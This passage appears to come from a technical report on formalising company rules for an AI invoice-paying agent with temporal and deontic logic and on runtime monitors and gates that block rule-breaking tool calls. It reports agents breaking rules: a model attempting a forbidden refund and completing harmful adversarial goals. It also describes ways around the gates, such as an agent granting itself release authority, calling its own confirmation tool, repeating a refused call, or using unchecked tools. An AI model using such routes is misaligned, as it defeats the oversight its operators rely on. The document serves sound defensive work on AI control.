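PE, the operator for explicit permission, lets the company state that the agent may make approved payments. The approval rule only forbids unapproved ones. Adding valid(x) → PE exec(x) doesn't change which runs comply, because the agent is free not to use a permission and so can't break it. But if another department later forbids all payments to a supplier, that ban contradicts the permission for any approved payment to the supplier, and someone has to decide which rule has priority. If the permission had been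 left out, the ban would apply and nobody would learn that the two departments disagree.

A manager's approval also changes what is permitted. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, describe this as a person's power to change a duty or permission at the next moment by acting now. They acknowledge that their formula expresses physical ability rather than legal authority. For example, an agent that can write to the approval log is physically able to produce an approval that it has no authority to give.

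### Duties with deadlines

Governatori distinguishes two kinds of obligation. A maintenance obligation must hold at every moment while it is in force, like the duty to leave L1 alone. An achievement obligation must be met at least once in that time, like the duty to book a payment. The booking duty is a liveness property, so the company adds a deadline. With F[0,24h] for "within the next 24 hours", it becomes

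for all x: G (pay(x) → OB F[0,24h] booked(x))

The order of the operators determines when the duty begins. OB F booked(x) means that the agent has a duty now to book the payment at some point. F OB booked(x) means that at some point the agent will have a duty to book it then, so it may have no duty yet. Rong and Ding use the second form for a promise without a date.

If 24 hours pass without an entry, the purely temporal rule, with F[0,24h] and no OB, is false for good. It doesn't settle whether the agent should still write the entry. The company probably wants the duty to continue until the agent meets it:

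for all x: G (pay(x) → (OB F booked(x)) W booked(x))

A duty to obtain prior approval for a payment can't continue in this way, because nobody can approve the payment in advance once the money has left.

An action that came too early can also appear to meet a duty. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) identifies this problem for norms with deadlines: a similar action from before the norm became active can satisfy them. Suppose the agent must notify the manager within 24 hours of paying without approval. If the monitor checks for *once notified(18)* at the deadline, a message about invoice 18 from the week before is enough. The monitor should start counting at the breach:

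overdue(x) = ¬notified(x) since[24h,∞) breach(x)

This is true when the breach happened at least 24 hours ago and no notice has followed it.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The duty to notify the manager after an unapproved payment is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which means that it arises when another duty is broken. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic can't handle such duties properly. His example has four sentences:

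1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four can be true together. In standard deontic logic, however, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, because in every acceptable world he goes, and in every acceptable world he tells them if he goes. The last two imply that he ought not to tell them. These conclusions are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, which requires at least one acceptable world.

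The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers some quick repairs. Dropping the assumption that there is an acceptable world removes the contradiction, but then every act is both obligatory and forbidden. Another repair moves the "ought" within a sentence. If sentence 2 becomes "if he goes, he ought to tell them", it is true merely because he doesn't go. If sentence 3 becomes "it ought to be that, if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", it follows from sentence 1. Either change makes a rule redundant when it should be independent of the others.

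The same problem arises for the invoice agent if the company also bans false alarms. The agent ought not to pay without approval, and it ought to be that, if it makes no such payment, it sends no breach notice. If it does make one, it ought to send a notice. When the agent pays invoice 18 without approval, the logic implies both that it ought to send the notice and that it ought not to. If the company instead says only that the agent need not send a notice when nothing is wrong, the contradiction disappears. But the logic still combines the remaining duties into a single duty to make no unapproved payment and also notify the manager of one. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity.

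One solution makes obligations conditional, so that OB(notify | breach) means "given a breach, the agent ought to notify". Carmo and Jones (2002) build on this and separate ideal from actual duties. Ideally, the Jones in the example goes and tells his neighbours, but since he has decided not to go, his actual duty is to stay silent. The encyclopedia article objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that the duties are in force at different times. On that view, the agent's duty not to pay lasts until it pays, and its duty to notify begins afterwards.

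Time doesn't solve every version, though. Gupta and colleagues repeat one from Prakken and Sergot in which there ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign, and there is a dog. There can be a dog and no sign at the same moment, so neither duty comes first.

### One repair duty for each rule

| Rule | Breach | Repair duty | Difficulty |
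|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent pays invoice 18 without approval | Notify the manager and reverse the payment | The supplier may refuse to return the money |
| Unaltered records | The agent changes L1 from 4,200 to 2,400 euros | Restore the amount and report the change | Editing L1 again is another alteration |
| Sourced claims | The report has a claim without a source | Mark the claim as unsourced | A mark added later may come too late |

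For the payment, the duty should be to request a refund, because the agent can't force the supplier to pay one.

For the ledger, the repair can break the rule a second time, because writing 4,200 back into L1 alters L1 again. An exception for restorations would need a check that the new content matches the original, or the agent could call any edit a restoration. Having the agent add a correction entry with the original amount is simpler, and the rule already allows it.

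The third case resembles the dog and the sign. The agent sends the report as one event, so the unsourced claim and its mark belong to the same position:

for all c: G (asserts(c) ∧ ¬sourced(c) → marked(c))

F marked(c) would let the agent add the mark a week later, after the manager has relied on the claim. The company also has to decide whether a marked claim is fully acceptable. If it is, the rule is "every claim has a source or a mark", and an agent can comply by marking everything. If the mark only limits the damage, OB sourced(c) remains in force and the report still counts as second best.

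### What does G (violation → F repair) capture?

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, argue that plain LTL can handle repair duties. Their approach, applied to a single invoice x, puts every run into exactly one of three classes:

- Clean: G ¬breach(x)
- Repaired: F breach(x) ∧ G (breach(x) → F repaired(x))
- Unrepaired: F (breach(x) ∧ ¬F repaired(x))

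Alechina and colleagues wrote this in reply to Governatori, who had introduced a special operator for compensation. That operator accepts a run if at least one breach is followed by a repair, so it accepts a run in which the agent pays invoice 18 without approval, repairs the damage and then pays it again. Their formulas correctly put this run in the third class.

The single formula G (breach(x) → F repaired(x)) covers less than the three classes do. It is true on both clean and repaired runs, so it doesn't rank asking the manager above paying first and apologising later. The company therefore has to keep the original approval formula as well. The variable x is needed here too, or one notice would count as a repair for ten unapproved payments. The formula has no deadline, though Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real repairs would have one. It also doesn't specify who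 must make the repair, so the company has to include that person or agent in the predicate.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) ranks outcomes by giving each norm a weight. Suppose an unapproved payment has weight 10 and a missing notice has weight 3. A run with neither breach scores 0, a run with an unapproved payment followed by the required notice scores 10, and a run with both breaches scores 13. The agent should choose the outcome with the lowest score still available. The logic also lets an act be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. If privacy law requires the agent to delete an entry that a legal hold protects, the agent can still compare the two breaches. However, someone has to choose the weights, and if they are poorly chosen, the agent might treat an unapproved payment as an acceptable trade-off.

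### Norms as constraints in answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) represents facts and rules so that a solver can find every consistent set of conclusions, each of which can stand for a possible world. Gupta and colleagues translate an obligation OB p into the constraint `:- not p`, which rejects every world where p can't be established. The constraint never adds p to a world, so an obligation doesn't make its own content true.

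If the constraint were unconditional, a broken duty would leave no possible world. They therefore write it so that the solver drops it when the facts show a breach. In Chisholm's example, the solver drops the duty to go because Jones doesn't go. The only world left is one where he neither goes nor tells his neighbours, and no contradiction arises. For invoice 18, the solver would drop the ban on that payment because the breach is recorded, and the constraint "if breach, then notified" would rule out every world without a notice.

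This makes the puzzle easy to compute, but it treats broken duties much like excused ones. In the longer example, a man has to return a borrowed car by noon with its battery charged. The solver drops the noon deadline if he is sick, and the battery duty if he has no money. The program names each exception, such as `fail_to_return_by_noon`, and the output lists the ones that applied. An invoice company would need separate names for "the manager waived this duty" and "the agent broke it".

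Gupta and colleagues present their method as an alternative to Alan Anderson's older definition of "p is obligatory" as "without p, there is necessarily a violation". They repeat an objection to Anderson's definition, that some duties, such as kindness to strangers, carry no sanction. That objection matters less for an agent, because a violation can be an event in the log with no punishment attached. Their named exceptions work in much the same way.

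### Permissions that carry duties

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) present AgenticRei, which checks each tool call and each message between agents against a deontic policy. A permission can carry a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company machine, but must then notify the head of information security. Before returning the tool's result, the system records the duty with a deadline and adds the text of the duty to the result so that the agent reads it. If the deadline passes, the system alerts someone.

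Their most detailed policy covers a payments agent:

- The agent may not make a high-value payment by itself.
- It may make one with an approval from the treasury, and this permission has priority over the ban.
- The permitted payment creates a duty to file a report with FinCEN, the US authority for financial crime, within 15 days.
- A dispensation releases the agent from that duty if the other party is legally exempt.

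The printed code doesn't fully match this description. The 15-day limit appears only in a comment, which the rule engine doesn't interpret. The permission requires a credential issued by the treasury but doesn't tie it to a particular payment or amount, so the policy lacks approval binding. The reporting duty applies to every payment with treasury approval, although the text limits it to payments above a reporting threshold. The policy also denies whatever it doesn't explicitly permit, so it would block small payments that have no treasury approval. These faults are in a short illustration and are easy to fix, but they show that deontic operators don't prevent the mistakes that occur in temporal formulas.

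Joshi and colleagues evaluated the system with worked examples and preliminary timings, in which each decision took under 10 milliseconds on a single machine. The prototype checks credentials by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a signature. Joshi and colleagues didn't measure how often agents fulfill their duties. They say the system issues duties reliably but can only track whether agents fulfill them.

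According to Joshi and colleagues, Rego and Cedar, two common policy languages, have no built-in construct for obligations, so a policy author has to write a separate rule that checks whether the required event occurred. They consider this a workaround, though a temporal monitor does roughly the same thing. They note that XACML, an older policy language, does attach obligations to decisions, but object that it doesn't track them afterwards.

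### Duties and time in the EU AI Act

Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, went through the Act to find out which kinds of logic it would need. Several of its duties combine obligation with time:

- Article 23 requires importers to verify that a high-risk system conforms to the Act before they place it on the market. This has the same form as the approval rule.
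- Article 20 contains a contrary-to-duty obligation. A provider that has reason to consider its system non-conforming must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- Article 36 puts the second duty on someone else. If an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the national authority responsible for it must investigate.

The Article 20 duty depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe, so a formula based only on whether the system conforms would start the duty at the wrong moment. The invoice company must likewise choose whether a duty to report an altered entry begins when someone alters it or when the agent finds out.

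The Article 36 case depends on the words "no longer". The Act allows an authority to designate only organisations that have met the requirements. Taken alone, this rule requires compliance only before designation. An organisation that later falls short hasn't broken that duty, so the duty to investigate is an ordinary one, triggered by a change. If the rule requires continuous compliance, the duty to investigate is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A formalisation has to adopt one of these readings, and the wording of the sentence about the investigation isn't enough to determine which.

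Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded the Act's prohibitions and some of its contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty has been violated, in a logic with conditional obligations. Automatic provers reached the expected conclusions. In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, a provider whose system conforms "must not" take corrective action. They acknowledge that "need not" may be the better reading, which would remove the puzzle's contradiction. They haven't yet encoded the Act's temporal duties. When they tried a logic that combines time, duty and agency, their tools couldn't confirm that it was consistent. Rong and Ding prove that a similar logic is decidable, so an algorithm can always settle whether a formula is valid. Their proof doesn't show that the algorithm would be fast enough for a statute.

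### Are deontic operators needed?

Governatori's main argument for a logic of obligation and permission uses an invented privacy law. The law forbids collecting personal data without a court order, but excuses an organisation that destroys the data before looking at it. Only organisations permitted to collect personal data may collect medical data. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal data unread. Destroying the personal data excuses its collection but doesn't make it permitted, so collecting the medical data is illegal. Governatori's LTL version of the law nevertheless accepts this sequence of events.

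Alechina and colleagues reply that the translation is at fault. Governatori had written "permitted" as F, so that "collection is permitted" became "collection will eventually happen". They replace the permission with the condition that grants it, the court order, and their formulas then classify the run as a violation. The reply succeeds for this example, and the same method works for the invoice agent. A rule that the agent may announce a payment to the supplier only if it is permitted to pay becomes

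for all x: G (announced(x) → valid(x))

The method requires the author to know every condition for the permission. If the treasury later adds an exception, each formula that copied the old conditions becomes wrong. The company can avoid this by defining one predicate, maypay(x), and using it in every formula that needs the permission. That predicate serves the same purpose as PE pay(x) without requiring a new logic.

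Governatori also argues that a violation shouldn't make a system inconsistent. This objection applies to methods that combine the rules and the agent's behaviour into one set of formulas and test whether the set is consistent. A monitor instead evaluates each rule on the trace, so it can report that one is false and continue with the others.

For the three rules, temporal formulas with explicit breach events are therefore enough to separate clean, repaired and unrepaired runs, and programs already exist to check them. Deontic operators are more useful in the policy itself, where people need to see who may do what, which permission overrides which ban, and when someone can waive a duty. A company can write the policy in those terms and turn each duty into events for the monitor:

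for all x: G (due(x) → F[0,24h] (done(x) ∨ waived(x)))

Like an approval, the waiver must come through a channel the agent can't write to.

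## How is an agent checked and stopped while it runs?

A program that checks the approval rule during a run can keep a short summary of the past and update it after each event, so it doesn't have to reread the whole trace at every payment.

### A monitor for the approval rule, event by event

Without the time limit, the rule requires each payment to have an approval that no other payment or revocation has followed:

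for all x: G (pay(x) → prev(¬(pay(x) ∨ revoked(x)) since approved(x)))

Let usable(x) stand for the *since* part. It is true at the current event in two cases:

- The current event approves x.
- usable(x) was true at the previous event, and the current event neither pays nor revokes x.

The monitor therefore needs to store only one "yes" or "no" per invoice, which it can do by keeping a list of invoices with a usable approval. Because the formula uses prev, the monitor checks each payment against the list as it stood before that payment, then updates the list.

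| Event | List before | Result | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. approved(17) | empty | No payment to check | 17 |
| 2. approved(18) | 17 | No payment to check | 17, 18 |
| 3. pay(17) | 17, 18 | 17 is on the list, so the payment complies | 18 |
| 4. revoked(18) | 18 | No payment to check | empty |
| 5. pay(18) | empty | 18 is not on the list, so the rule is broken | empty |

For a single invoice, the same monitor is a state machine with three states: "no usable approval", "usable approval" and "broken". An approval moves it from the first state to the second, and a payment or revocation moves it back. A payment in the first state moves it to "broken", which it never leaves. The list is more practical when the invoice numbers aren't known in advance, because the monitor can add an entry for each new invoice.

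To check the time limit, the monitor stores the time of the latest approval next to each invoice. It can delete an entry once the approval has expired, because no later payment can use it. Without a time limit, the list grows with every approved invoice that remains unpaid.

Some rules need more than a record of whether something happened. For example, a limit of 50,000 euros per supplier in any 30 days requires a running total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that plain past-time logic has no sums or rates. Such a rule therefore needs a language with aggregation.

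### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

While the run continues, the monitor can give one of three verdicts on a rule:

- Broken: the rule is false however the run continues.
- Can no longer be broken: the rule is true however the run continues.
- Still open: the rest of the run will decide.

| Rule | Broken | Can no longer be broken |
|---|---|---|
| ¬pay(17) W approved(17) | At a payment before any approval | At the first approval, if no payment came before it |
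| The single-use rule above | At the first payment without a usable approval | Never, since another payment could follow |
| F pay(17) | Never during the run | At the payment |
| G (pay(17) → F booked(17)) | Never during the run | Never during the run |

The monitor can't determine whether the last rule, a liveness property, is satisfied or violated until the run ends. A missing entry may still come, and after booking one payment, the agent may pay the invoice again without booking the second payment.

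The "still open" verdict covers both a run with an unbooked payment and a run with none. RV-LTL, a variant of LTL, separates the two according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. The run with an unbooked payment gets the verdict "presumably violated", and the other gets "presumably satisfied". An accountant could use the "presumably violated" runs as a list of work still to do.

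### What can a gate enforce?

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes security automata, state machines that check each action of a program before it happens and end the program if the action isn't allowed. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The approval rule is a safety property, and the three-state machine becomes a security automaton if it ends the run instead of entering "broken".

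*VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents' tool packages, notes that later monitors can do more than halt a program. Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced, can also hold back an event or insert one. This lets a gate enforce some rules that Schneider's automata can't. One such rule is that every payment eventually gets a ledger entry. The gate can hold back each payment until the agent has also proposed the entry, and then carry out both. If the agent never proposes the entry, the gate never makes the payment, so the rule still holds.

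This doesn't work if the entry needs information that only the payment returns, such as the bank's reference number. In that case, the gate could make the payment first and then write the entry itself. In both designs, the rule depends on the gate running until it has finished the second step.

### Rules about one call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. The transfer to the son goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would need confirmation.

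AgentSpec offers four responses: ask the user, have a language model reconsider the action, run a substitute action, or stop. Substitute actions are important for agents that can't safely stop. A self-driving car, for instance, can slow down or switch on its hazard lights instead. In the published tests, AgentSpec intercepted over 90 percent of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions of simulated household robots, and added milliseconds of delay.

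The language has no temporal operators. A company could still write the approval rule, with the payment as the trigger and "no usable approval" as the condition, but it would have to write its own code to maintain the list of usable approvals.

The same applies to Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A Cedar policy evaluates one request at a time, based on who wants to do what to which object and on any other facts the application supplies. It can permit a payment if the application supplies the fact "usable approval: yes", but it can't derive that fact from earlier requests. The company could therefore run the monitor alongside Cedar and pass it the monitor's result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which replays recorded attacks through MonPoly, also treats trace monitoring as a complement to rules about single calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), Amazon has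 recently added temporal policies under the name Dogwood, though it remains unclear how Amazon uses them.

### Agent-C: a solver checks each call

Agent-C, the system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has ordering built into its rules. A simple approval rule would be

Before(pay(invoice = x), True, approve(invoice = y), x == y)

Agent-C translates this rule into first-order logic with explicit times: for every time t at which the agent calls pay(x), there is an earlier time at which it called approve(x). It adds the trace so far and the proposed call as facts. It then uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether any complete run could begin this way and satisfy every rule. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. If Z3 finds none, or gives no answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call.

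With an open-weight model, Agent-C works inside the generation of the call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one by one. Agent-C checks the type of each and has the model rewrite any that don't fit.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C queries the solver.
4. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool name and has the model try again.

Commercial providers don't give enough access to delete and rewrite output, so Agent-C sends their models the whole prompt again. On the small model Qwen3-8B, deleting and rewriting produced up to 54 percent less output text than prompting again, and the agent's task completion rate was three to six percentage points higher.

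Rules can also depend on facts in the company's systems. In one test, a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to do this even though its prompt contained a rule against it. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked the call. This assumes that no other process changes the data at the same time.

Agent-C gives weaker protection to duties that come after an action. When the model tries to end a run, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether it may. If a duty is still unfulfilled, the run can end with an error label, and nothing forces the agent to perform the duty. The proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end without this label. An invoice agent could therefore make a payment and stop without recording it in the ledger, and Agent-C would report the omission but not prevent it.

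### What does 100 percent conformance mean?

The team tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, all simulated, in which a language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each group. In these, the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling somebody else's order.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | With Agent-C |
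|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules, ordinary retail | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Followed the rules, ordinary airline | 70.0% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Followed the rules, adversarial retail | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Followed the rules, adversarial airline | 47.1% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Followed the rules, all tasks | 77.4% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Completed the task within the rules | 66.1% | 69.3% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

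The last row covers only the ordinary tasks. Its figures come from the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* and match the paper's detailed results. The preprint's abstract gives higher figures.

The 100 percent conformance score follows from the design, as it did in Yang and colleagues' robot tests, because the same policies are used to block calls and to define conformance. A lower score would have indicated a programming error or a mistranslated rule. If the company forgot to write a rule, the agent could break it in every run and still score 100 percent.

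The harm measure is more independent, because the team listed the harmful calls for each adversarial task by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29.4 percent of the retail tasks and 11.8 percent of the airline tasks without Agent-C, and in none of them with it. There were only 34 adversarial tasks, so the true rate with Agent-C could still be as high as about 10 percent.

The rise in completed tasks is small and partly due to how completion is defined. An agent that does what the customer asked but breaks a rule on the way gets no credit, so preventing breaches can raise the score even if the agent becomes no better at the work. The gate evidently didn't stop the agent from completing tasks, but it did make the agent slower. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with the gate, compared with 333 without any check and 409 with AgentSpec.

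AgentSpec reached 84 percent conformance with that model on the ordinary retail tasks. The gap may partly reflect how the AgentSpec rules were written, because the Agent-C paper supplied its own rules for this test and AgentSpec accepts any programmable condition.

Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit confirmation, and the team added a tool that records it in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could satisfy the rule without asking the customer. That would be unsafe for payments, so the invoice company would need the separate approval channel described earlier.

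### AgentLTL: checking each prefix

AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's language, checks each tool call just before the tool runs, without interfering with the model's text generation. When a call breaks a rule, AgentLTL logs the breach, blocks the call with a warning, blocks the call and ends the run after repeated breaches, or ends the run at once, depending on the rule's severity.

AgentLTL and Agent-C define the predicate Before differently. AgentLTL's version compares only the first use of each tool. If the agent gets approval for invoice 17, pays it and then pays invoice 18 without approval, "approve before pay" is still true. The predicate is false if a run ends without any payment. Agent-C's version covers every payment and is true if there are none. In AgentLTL, a company that wants each invoice approved before it is paid would use ¬pay(x) W approved(x), with its own predicates to check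 whether invoice x is paid or approved at a given position in the run.

| | Form of a rule | History available to the rule | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Trigger, conditions, response | Whatever the conditions' code stores | Ask the user, have a model reconsider, substitute an action, stop |
| Cedar | Permit or forbid a request | Only what the application supplies | Deny the request |
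| Agent-C | Predicates such as Before and After | Earlier calls and results, plus current data in the tools | Have the model generate another call |
| AgentLTL | LTL formulas and ready-made predicates | Earlier calls with arguments and results | Log, warn, block or end the run |

The next table gives the detailed scores from Elkoussy and Perez's test of seven models. The score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied, from 0 to 1.

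| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End after three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The paper's text states that ending the run was the worst setting for four models, but in these figures it was the worst for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. For Qwen3.5-397B it was the best.

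An agent can score low in the last column without having done more forbidden things, because the rules also require certain calls in a certain order, and a run that ends early loses points for the required calls it didn't make. This is a fair measure for an agent that sorts data, but when an agent that pays invoices stops before a forbidden payment, the run may be better than its score suggests.

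### Compliance as a training reward

The same score can serve as a reward in training. A model that gets half of a procedure right scores higher than one that gets none of it right, so training can reinforce partial compliance. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 short procedures. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correct answer and a quarter for similarity to the ideal run.

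On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and correct answers rose from 13 to 57 percent, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. Correct answers also rose from 8 to 46 percent on two kinds of procedure that the model hadn't seen in training, so it learned more than a fixed list of calls. The reward combined all three parts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the compliance part. The trained model still got no answer right on one of the hardest procedures, which combines nested loops with branching.

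Training of this kind could reduce the number of calls a gate has to refuse, but a model with a score of 0.78 still needs the gate. Training also makes errors in the formula harder to fix, because a model trained on a faulty rule has to be retrained, whereas a gate only needs the rule corrected.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose the agent has paid invoice 17, and its next call breaks a rule. If the gate ends the run there, the payment has no ledger entry, so enforcing one rule has broken another. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this problem, but their tests don't measure it because the tools only did arithmetic and left nothing to undo.

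A company has several ways to reduce the harm:

- Refuse only the offending call, give the reason, and let the agent continue.
- Check the conditions for every step of a transaction before allowing the first.
- Keep a few calls available after a stop, such as writing the missing ledger entry and notifying the manager.
- Reverse the completed steps where possible, for example by requesting a refund.
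- Pause the run and hand it to a person.

Checking ahead works best when the steps are known. Before releasing the payment, the gate can check that the ledger is open for writing. But the database could still fail a minute later, so the company also needs one of the responses that apply after a payment.

Some evidence on refusing single calls comes from a simulation in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), where a planner had to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility. The planner was an ordinary program that didn't know the rules on sharing records and chose the fastest facility. It broke a rule in 77 percent of 400 runs without a gate, and in none with a gate that refused the rule-breaking call and reported the kind of rule involved. Of the 308 runs with a refusal, about 80 percent still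 ended in a permitted delivery, usually after two extra tool calls. The other 60 failed because no permitted facility was reachable.

The planner had a programmed reaction to each kind of refusal, so a language model might recover less often. Kekatos and colleagues also ran a small test with Llama 3.2 3B as the planner. In the runs without an attack, the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, so enforcement can hinder the agent even when nobody is trying to cause harm.

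After refusing a call, AgentLTL lets it through if the agent repeats it. This is sensible when a rule may be wrong and the action is harmless, but for a payment it would let the agent override the manager by repeating the call.

### Agents working in parallel

The monitor described so far reads events in a single order. When several agents work at once and send each other messages, an agent may have to make a decision without knowing about an event that comes earlier in the log. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. One agent runs tests, another scans for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge a change into the program. The change passes its tests, and the committer receives the report. A later test fails, but the committer decides before the report of that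 failure arrives.

In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a monitor that reads this log would block the merge. The committer can't know about the failure yet. Causal Past Logic evaluates a condition only on events that the deciding agent could know about, which means events connected to the decision by a chain of messages and local steps. The operator @A moves to the latest such event of agent A. The condition on the tests is roughly

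@Tester(¬(failed ∨ pending) since passed)

"Pending" marks the start of a new round of tests, so an old pass can't count toward it. A separate condition requires the test result to be for the version of the program the committer is about to merge. In the example, both conditions are met, but the committer still merges a faulty change.

Each agent runs its own monitor, which keeps a table with the latest known value of each part of the formula for every agent and a count of how many of that agent's events it knows about. Each message carries a copy of the sender's table, and the recipient uses the counts to tell which entries are newer. Bollig proves that the values in these tables match the definition of the logic, and checks the central part of the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

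For the invoice company, a condition of this kind shows whether the payment agent acted properly on what it knew. It doesn't prevent a payment after the manager has revoked the approval if the agent hasn't yet received the revocation. It also can't guarantee that each approval is used only once, because two payment agents may each be unaware of the other's payment. That guarantee requires a shared record of used approvals, as in EffectMatch.

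The wording of the condition can make this worse. If the payment agent hasn't received any message from the manager, @Manager(revoked) is false, so its negation, "not revoked", is true. A rule that checks only for "not revoked" would then permit the payment. The company should require a visible approval instead.

### Rules about place, history and meaning

A monitor can detect some breaches only by combining different kinds of information. In Kekatos and colleagues' main example, a military planning agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable by itself, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not display the medical marking. To refuse the last call, the monitor needs a record of the marking, the location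 of the front line and a way to interpret the text.

These three aspects are checked separately. Rules about history use MFOTL. Rules about place use a map that includes both physical locations and computer systems, so the same method can determine where an aircraft can fly and where a record can travel. Place is kept separate because no single MFOTL formula can express, for networks of every size, whether a record can reach a forbidden system through any number of open channels. For a small, known network, one could list all the paths, but the agent may open new channels during the run.

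For each proposed call, the system applies the call's effect to a copy of its model of the world, runs the three checks on the copy, and carries out the call only if they permit it. The check on meaning may be inconclusive, so the system labels uncertain results "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". The company can choose whether to send a presumed violation to a person or refuse the call.

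The team tested this on nine attacks and nine harmless sequences of calls.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Place and history | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| History and meaning | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Place and meaning | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, presumed breaches go to a person | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
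| All three, presumed breaches refused | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A control that judges each call alone | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The control in the last row had no memory, so it couldn't distinguish a record that had been cleared for release from one that hadn't. It missed attacks and blocked legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues built this control in the style of AgentSpec and designed the attacks to break their own rules, so the comparison favours their system. They also tested the full system on 400 random variations for each of two settings. It made no errors, but the variations all came from the same seven families of scenario. The check on meaning only looks for words on a fixed list, so an attacker could avoid it by paraphrasing.

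Their attempts to get around the gate are more informative. Three tools could place a record in a forbidden system because nobody had connected them to the check on place. The agent could also satisfy the rule on history by issuing itself the authority to release a record. The team fixed both flaws, the second by recording who issued each authority and ignoring any issued by the agent. They also added a test that attempts a forbidden placement with every tool that can place a record, and passes only if every attempt is refused. The invoice company could run the same kind of test on every tool that can move money, including the shell if the agent can reach the bank through it.

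## Can compliance be proved before the agent runs?

A proof before deployment would cover every run the system allows, while trying a forbidden payment with every tool tests only the routes someone thought of. Nobody can prove much about what a language model will output, so these methods treat the model as a component that may output anything and verify the program around it. If that program carries out a payment only after an approval, the rule holds whatever the model writes.

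### A workflow with a faulty retry

Suppose the program takes each invoice through six steps. The language model, the manager or the bank may determine which of the possible steps comes next.

| Step | What happens | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| read | The agent opens the invoice | ask |
| ask | The agent asks the manager to approve it | approved, close, retry |
| approved | The manager approves | pay |
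| pay | The agent sends the payment to the bank | close, retry |
| retry | The program waits after an error | pay |
| close | The agent records the outcome | none |

If the manager refuses, the invoice goes to *close*. A developer wrote *retry* for bank errors, where resending the payment makes sense. Later, someone also sent approval requests to *retry* when the manager didn't reply in time.

Model checking searches all runs of such a workflow for one that breaks a formula. For the rule ¬pay W approved, it looks for a run that satisfies the negation, ¬approved U pay: a payment comes, and no approval comes before it. (The negation is this short because no event is both a payment and an approval.) An automaton for the negation has three states:

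- Waiting: neither an approval nor a payment has come yet.
- Safe: an approval came first. The automaton stays here.
- Broken: a payment came first. The automaton stays here too.

The search combines each workflow step with the state of the automaton after that step, and follows every possible next step.

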